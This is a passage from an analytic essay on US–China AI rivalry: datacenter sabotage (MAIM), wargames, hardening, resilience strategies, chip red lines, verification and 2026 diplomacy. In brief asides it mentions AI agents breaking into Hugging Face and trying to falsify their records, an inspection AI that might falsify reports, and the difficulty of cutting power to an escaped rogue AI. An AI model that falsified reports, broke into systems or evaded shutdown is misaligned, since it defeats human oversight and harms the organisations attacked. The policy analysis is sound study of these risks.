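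These games resemble case 2, except that both sides race and both attack. They fit neither picture of sabotage very well, because the threat of sabotage didn't deter the teams and actual sabotage didn't usually lead to war.

The hacking may not even have helped the side that was behind. Suppose the leader needs four months to finish and its rival needs six, and each cuts the other's speed by a quarter. They then need about 5.3 and 8 months, so the gap grows from two months to about 2.7, and the trailing state still loses, though later. A player who understood this might keep hacking out of habit or for lack of a better idea, or might start to consider something more drastic.

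Abecassis's observation also calls for caution because the organisers of games like these normally decide what an attack achieves, either directly or through a rule they have written. If they think that sabotage causes modest delays, it will cause modest delays in the game. The players' choices are evidence about how people behave when sabotage is weak, but the weakness is an assumption. The exercises behind *AI 2027* therefore can't confirm what the scenario assumes about failed cyberattacks, because the same people's judgement probably shaped both.

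### How much such games prove

Six runs of a game are too few to estimate reliably how often something would happen. If none of the six groups in Two Moonshots had recommended bombing a datacenter, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the four groups in Robot Insurgency, the limit would be 53 percent. These limits apply to invited experts playing a two-hour game, and presidents facing a real decision might act differently.

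Two researchers who reviewed wargames for War on the Rocks in September 2026 found that most games described as analytic hadn't dealt properly with statistical significance or bias, or included enough control games. Wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, mainly because they are expensive. Another War on the Rocks article defends games played only once or twice, arguing that their value is in showing how and why players reached their decisions. The discussion afterwards, when players explain their decisions, matters as much as the moves.

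By that standard, the RAND exercises hold up fairly well. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which questions officials would ask and which capabilities they would find lacking, and four groups are enough to show that everyone wants to know who carried out an attack. The researchers plan to look for trends and judge which policies are best only after running the same scenario enough times.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used a stricter method. In 2023, researchers ran crisis games as a randomised trial, randomly assigning what players knew about the rival's AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. This is mildly reassuring if you expect governments to panic when a rival pulls ahead, but the games concerned military uses of AI, and players had no reason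 to think their country's survival depended on the gap in AI.

Nobody seems to have tried the same method on sabotage. An organiser could tell half of the groups playing the leader that an attack on their project would succeed nine times in ten, tell the rest three times in ten, and count how many in each half held back. If the true rates of holding back were 60 and 30 percent, about 40 groups in each half would probably be enough to detect the difference. RAND has already run hundreds of games, so 80 more is possible.

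## Keeping projects vulnerable or making them resilient

Governments will have to choose a policy whether or not anyone runs those extra games. The main proposals are all meant to prevent a war over AI, or at least to avoid losing one, but each targets a different part of the contest.

| Proposal | What it tries to change | What it asks of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI projects vulnerable | A bid for dominance becomes visible and likely to fail | Inspections and open construction |
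| Harden, conceal and retaliate | Sabotage fails or costs too much | Nothing |
| Ride out the race | A state can survive losing | Nothing |
| Restraint and resilience | Both sides have less fear of sudden attack or defeat | A matching promise |
| Earlier red lines | Violations become easy to see | Limits on chips or datacenters |

### Staying open to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve MAIM deliberately, because it could easily disappear. If AI comes to need far fewer chips, or developers bury their datacenters, rivals will no longer be able to monitor a project or stop it.

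One measure is an agreed escalation ladder. Governments would tell one another in advance how they rank possible attacks by severity, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Even a distrustful rival could accept this, because it would keep all its weapons. But a government may treat the lowest-ranked attacks as permitted.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building datacenters in remote places, as Cold War planners kept missile silos away from cities. A state can do this alone, but only for new sites. The world's largest cluster of datacenters is already in Northern Virginia, on the edge of Washington, and will stay there.

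States would also agree not to fortify datacenters, much as the ABM Treaty kept most cities undefended. Satellites can usually detect digging. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's critique thinks a state could even impose this rule alone by threatening to attack any large underground datacenter.

Computer security is a harder problem. Barnett and Scher point out that it has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. The gap between what criminals and governments can do is probably narrowing, because cheap AI hacking may soon let criminals carry out attacks that only intelligence agencies could manage before. A developer that keeps criminals out may then keep the Chinese government out too.

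Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI for inspections. An AI system inside the datacenter would read the code and commands, then report only whether the site was building a forbidden kind of model. The owner could erase the AI afterwards, whereas a human inspector might remember trade secrets and pass them on. But both governments would have to trust the AI. The owner would worry that it leaked secrets, and the rival would worry that the owner had tampered with it or shown it false records. The AI might also falsify its reports, as some agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their records.

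Proponents of MAIM also suggest joint off-switches, which would let a government stop a rival's datacenter without bombing it. If both governments had to consent, a government that was cheating could refuse. If either could act alone, the trailing state could switch off the leader's project to catch up. A switch that stopped both countries' projects for a fixed period would be fairer, though the leader would still have more to lose from a long series of pauses.

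The switch also has to work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that American officials would have no quick, legal way to cut an escaped AI's electricity. In two recent cases, backup power kept datacenters running after they lost their grid connection. The paper is about a rogue AI, not a foreign rival, but China has little reason to rely on a switch that the US government couldn't operate on its own territory. Engineers would probably have to build the switch into the chips or the datacenter, and the law would have to allow its use.

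All these measures depend on a large change in what governments consider normal. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people now see training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a datacenter as unacceptable. Under MAIM, the largest training runs would be seen as closer to acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will adapt to strategic realities. They may well, but if they change only after the first attack, the change will come too late to deter it.

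### Hardening, concealment and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy. The United States would harden its AI projects and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. It would also hide its progress, so that China couldn't judge where or when to strike, or what would follow.

They present hardening as an option without recommending it outright. They call it "of course a risky strategy", but one that keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They also think it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. They compare hardening only with a badly organised version of MAIM, which leaves unclear whether hardening would be better than a version with working inspections.

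Part of the appeal of resilience is political. A president who negotiated under threat of sabotage might look weak, and MAIM would preserve today's balance of power when AI might offer a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. Wildeford and Delaney add that anti-war feeling at home could instead push the United States into a settlement it shouldn't accept.

The three parts of the policy partly conflict. Concealment makes it harder for China to detect a real race, but it also prevents the United States from showing that it isn't racing. China may then attack an ordinary project by mistake, or assume that every project it can't see is part of a race.

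A threat to answer a sabotaged training run with missiles may not be credible. When the Eisenhower administration announced in 1954 that it would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to deter aggression, critics likewise doubted that it would start a nuclear war over a minor attack. The United States also might not know whom to punish for the sabotage. The threat is much more believable as an answer to missile strikes. The defender of MAIM calls threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because they protect a project without concrete or better software, and thinks they are plausible but destabilising.

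### Making defeat survivable

Both policies assume that a state must either win the race or prevent its rival from winning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead aims for the United States to avoid strategic disaster however the race goes, even if another country reaches artificial general intelligence first.

The name echoes nuclear strategy. A country whose forces can survive an attack doesn't have to launch them at the first warning, so it has time to find out whether the warning is real. Similarly, a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait when its spies report that one may be near.

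The strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Rideout's great advantage is that it needs no treaty, inspectors or agreement about what counts as a dangerous project. But it does need defences that work against weapons nobody has seen yet. If a superintelligence could find every submarine and stop every missile, a state relying on rideout might have no working deterrent. The strategy is therefore most convincing to people who share Fearon's doubts about a decisive strategic advantage.

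In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives an economic reason for resilience. He argues that countries also compete over the long run, where success depends on the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles frequent accidents well could therefore overtake the one that won the initial race. Suppose AI adds 8 percent a year to one economy but accidents cost it 4 percent, while a more careful country gains 7 percent and loses 2. After 20 years, the careful country's economy will have grown by about 21 percent relative to the other's. But this can happen only if the winner of the initial race can't stop other countries from competing.

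### Whose resilience matters

The model in the previous section shows why resilience can calm a rival, whereas hardening a project alarms the rival. In the fourth case, the rival attacked just before the leader hardened its project, because it would gain 45 from the attack and lose 36.

That calculation assumed the rival would lose 100 if the leader won. If better defences at home cut the loss to 75, the attack would be worth only about 34, and the rival would hold back even though its last chance to attack was disappearing. Unlike hardening the leader's project, resilience makes defeat less frightening and doesn't give the rival a deadline for attacking.

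For resilience to discourage sabotage, the country that might attack has to be the resilient one. If the United States could survive a Chinese breakthrough, it would have less reason to adopt proposals to bomb Chinese datacenters. But whether China attacks American datacenters depends on how well China expects to survive an American breakthrough. The United States can't build China's defences, but it can avoid undermining them, for instance by not developing the means to track Chinese submarines. Some American defences against AI-enabled weapons might also stop Chinese missiles, which would revive the problem that led to the ABM Treaty.

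The Rideout strategy also includes protecting the American AI ecosystem, which could look to Beijing much like hardening a bid for dominance. A leader runs less risk if it protects its datacenters years before anyone expects superintelligence than if it starts in the final months. If the rival thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of a race, attacking before the protections are finished is worth 9 in the model, against the same cost of 36. Late 2026 may be rather late to start this work.

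Resilience is much less useful to a state that fears losing control of AI. Stronger power grids and hospitals would help it through accidents like those of 2026, but no country can be confident of surviving a superintelligence that nobody can contain. Since Rideout doesn't limit the pace of development, a government with this fear would still have a motive for sabotage.

### Mutual restraint

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction by making the first strike the basis of the system. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders could answer that a few very large sites matter most, at least until developers disperse their chips.

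His strategy has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They also work together on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others.
2. Each side learns as much as it can about the other's progress, and builds systems to detect misuse, loss of control and the source of attacks.
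3. The United States keeps investing in AI and its use across the economy, so that it never falls far enough behind to become desperate.
4. Society becomes more resilient, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice at operating when systems fail.

Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important and admits that promises alone wouldn't remove the fear. The leader could keep its promise and still gain a decisive advantage, and the trailing state would face the most pressure to break its own just before that happened. American officials don't fully trust China's long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese officials probably wouldn't trust an American pledge about datacenters any more than that. A promise could still help in quieter times, because planning an attack would be harder to justify at home.

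The strategy also has some internal tension. Like the policy that Wildeford and Delaney describe, it includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to make it resilient. It differs from that policy in making promises and having no plan to win outright, but a rival can't photograph either of these differences. As the United States hides more, it therefore has to do more to reassure China in other ways.

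The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant AI has to wait for experiments and factories, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. If that is right, a trailing state always has time to respond, and a preventive strike makes little sense.

Events since then support part of this view. Mazarr expected a chain of discrete AI threats to begin, possibly within months, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations later in the year. But the acceleration Amodei described in September makes a gradual arrival look less certain. Slow factories would still limit what a country could do with a sudden advance in software, but they wouldn't limit a cyberweapon much. Mazarr accepts that governments might act rashly if they expected a sudden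 threshold, even if they were wrong.

### Moving the red line back to chips

In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis would keep the threat but move the red line earlier, to chip production or large datacenters. He describes this as a shift from deterrence during advanced AI development to preventing that development altogether.

Chip factories are easier to watch than research. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialised machines from the Dutch company ASML. A factory takes years to build, so destroying one would cause a far longer delay than spoiling a training run. But TSMC's factories in Taiwan supply most of the American AI industry, and an attack there could start the war that the red line was meant to prevent. Chips already in use would keep running, and better algorithms would get more out of them, so governments would have to tighten the limit over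 time.

Limiting chips slows a lot of useful work, because the same chips can run a drug-discovery program, a customer service bot or an intelligence recursion. A late red line stops only the most dangerous research.

The model can compare early and late red lines. Suppose an early red line shrinks the leader's AI industry and lowers the value of holding back from 40 to 15, but also lets the rival detect every violation. The threat then deters the leader if attacks succeed more than 65 percent of the time. A late red line can't deter the leader in the model if the rival detects only half the violations. If the rival could detect 90 percent of them, a success rate of 47 percent would be enough, and there would be little reason to give up the extra benefits of a late red line. So the case for early red lines depends heavily on how unreliable inspections of research would be.

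Nuclear diplomats faced a similar choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three. They never closed the gap. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. They could do this because the detectable tests were separate from the rest. In AI, the visible parts are chips and datacenters, which ordinary businesses also use.

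Threats might be more acceptable if they enforced a rule that most countries had agreed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. Abecassis suggests also studying incentives, such as promising to share the benefits of AI with countries that comply.

Barnett and Scher propose that governments first build the technical and legal means to monitor and halt AI development, and decide later whether to order a halt. Until then, businesses could keep most of their AI, though they would have to accept monitoring.

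### What inspectors could check

Every proposal that relies on agreed limits needs a way to verify compliance. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one method. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would check that the snapshots matched the record.

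Inspectors could catch a forbidden training run by checking a random sample of chips. If the run used 1 percent of the chips at a declared site, the chance of missing it after checking *n* chips would be 0.99*ⁿ*, so a sample of 300 would catch it about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, because sampling declared sites wouldn't detect chips in a secret datacenter. A method designed for training would also need changes to catch an intelligence recursion, which consists largely of finished models doing research.

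The most thorough survey of verification options is probably RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. It found that states could eventually use six largely independent methods, based on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Several methods together would be harder to fool than one, but some of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

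Simpler tools are closer to use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that can help locate its chips. This could expose smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, and a government running a secret project would be very unlikely to install the software. A treaty that depended on new hardware would also have to deal with the millions of chips already in use.

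An agreement could therefore begin with declared datacenters, chip counts and human inspectors. Verifying with confidence what each datacenter was doing would take longer, so in a fast race there is a case for starting that work before anyone has agreed to a treaty.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The diplomacy of late 2026 is much more modest than any of these plans. In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

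*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue between the two countries the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing limits on systems vastly better than humans.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that the US and China would keep competing but had to avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they planned to share methods of testing AI models. This could help them agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, which any red line would require. The incident channel is less developed. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would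 staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. They did agree that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

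These steps could prevent some false alarms, but neither government has announced datacenter inspections or a limit on automated research. A rival therefore still has to rely mainly on its spies to learn whether a recursion has begun.

### Has any government made sabotage its policy?

No government appears to have announced that it will sabotage rivals' AI projects, or promised that it won't. The most prominent proposal to bomb Chinese datacenters came from the think tank CNAS, and WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy proposal", 2026) attributes it to an American expert, not to the government. The United States does openly use export controls to slow Chinese AI. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis asks why states don't already go further and treats the question as a subject for future research.

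Governments may already be sabotaging rival AI projects in secret, and they would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. But MAIM can work only if rivals know about the threat before they start a race. The superpowers may be able to disable each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, but neither has publicly said which AI activity would make it do so. Mazarr's alternative would also require the United States to commit publicly and formally not to attack Chinese AI projects, which it doesn't appear to have done.
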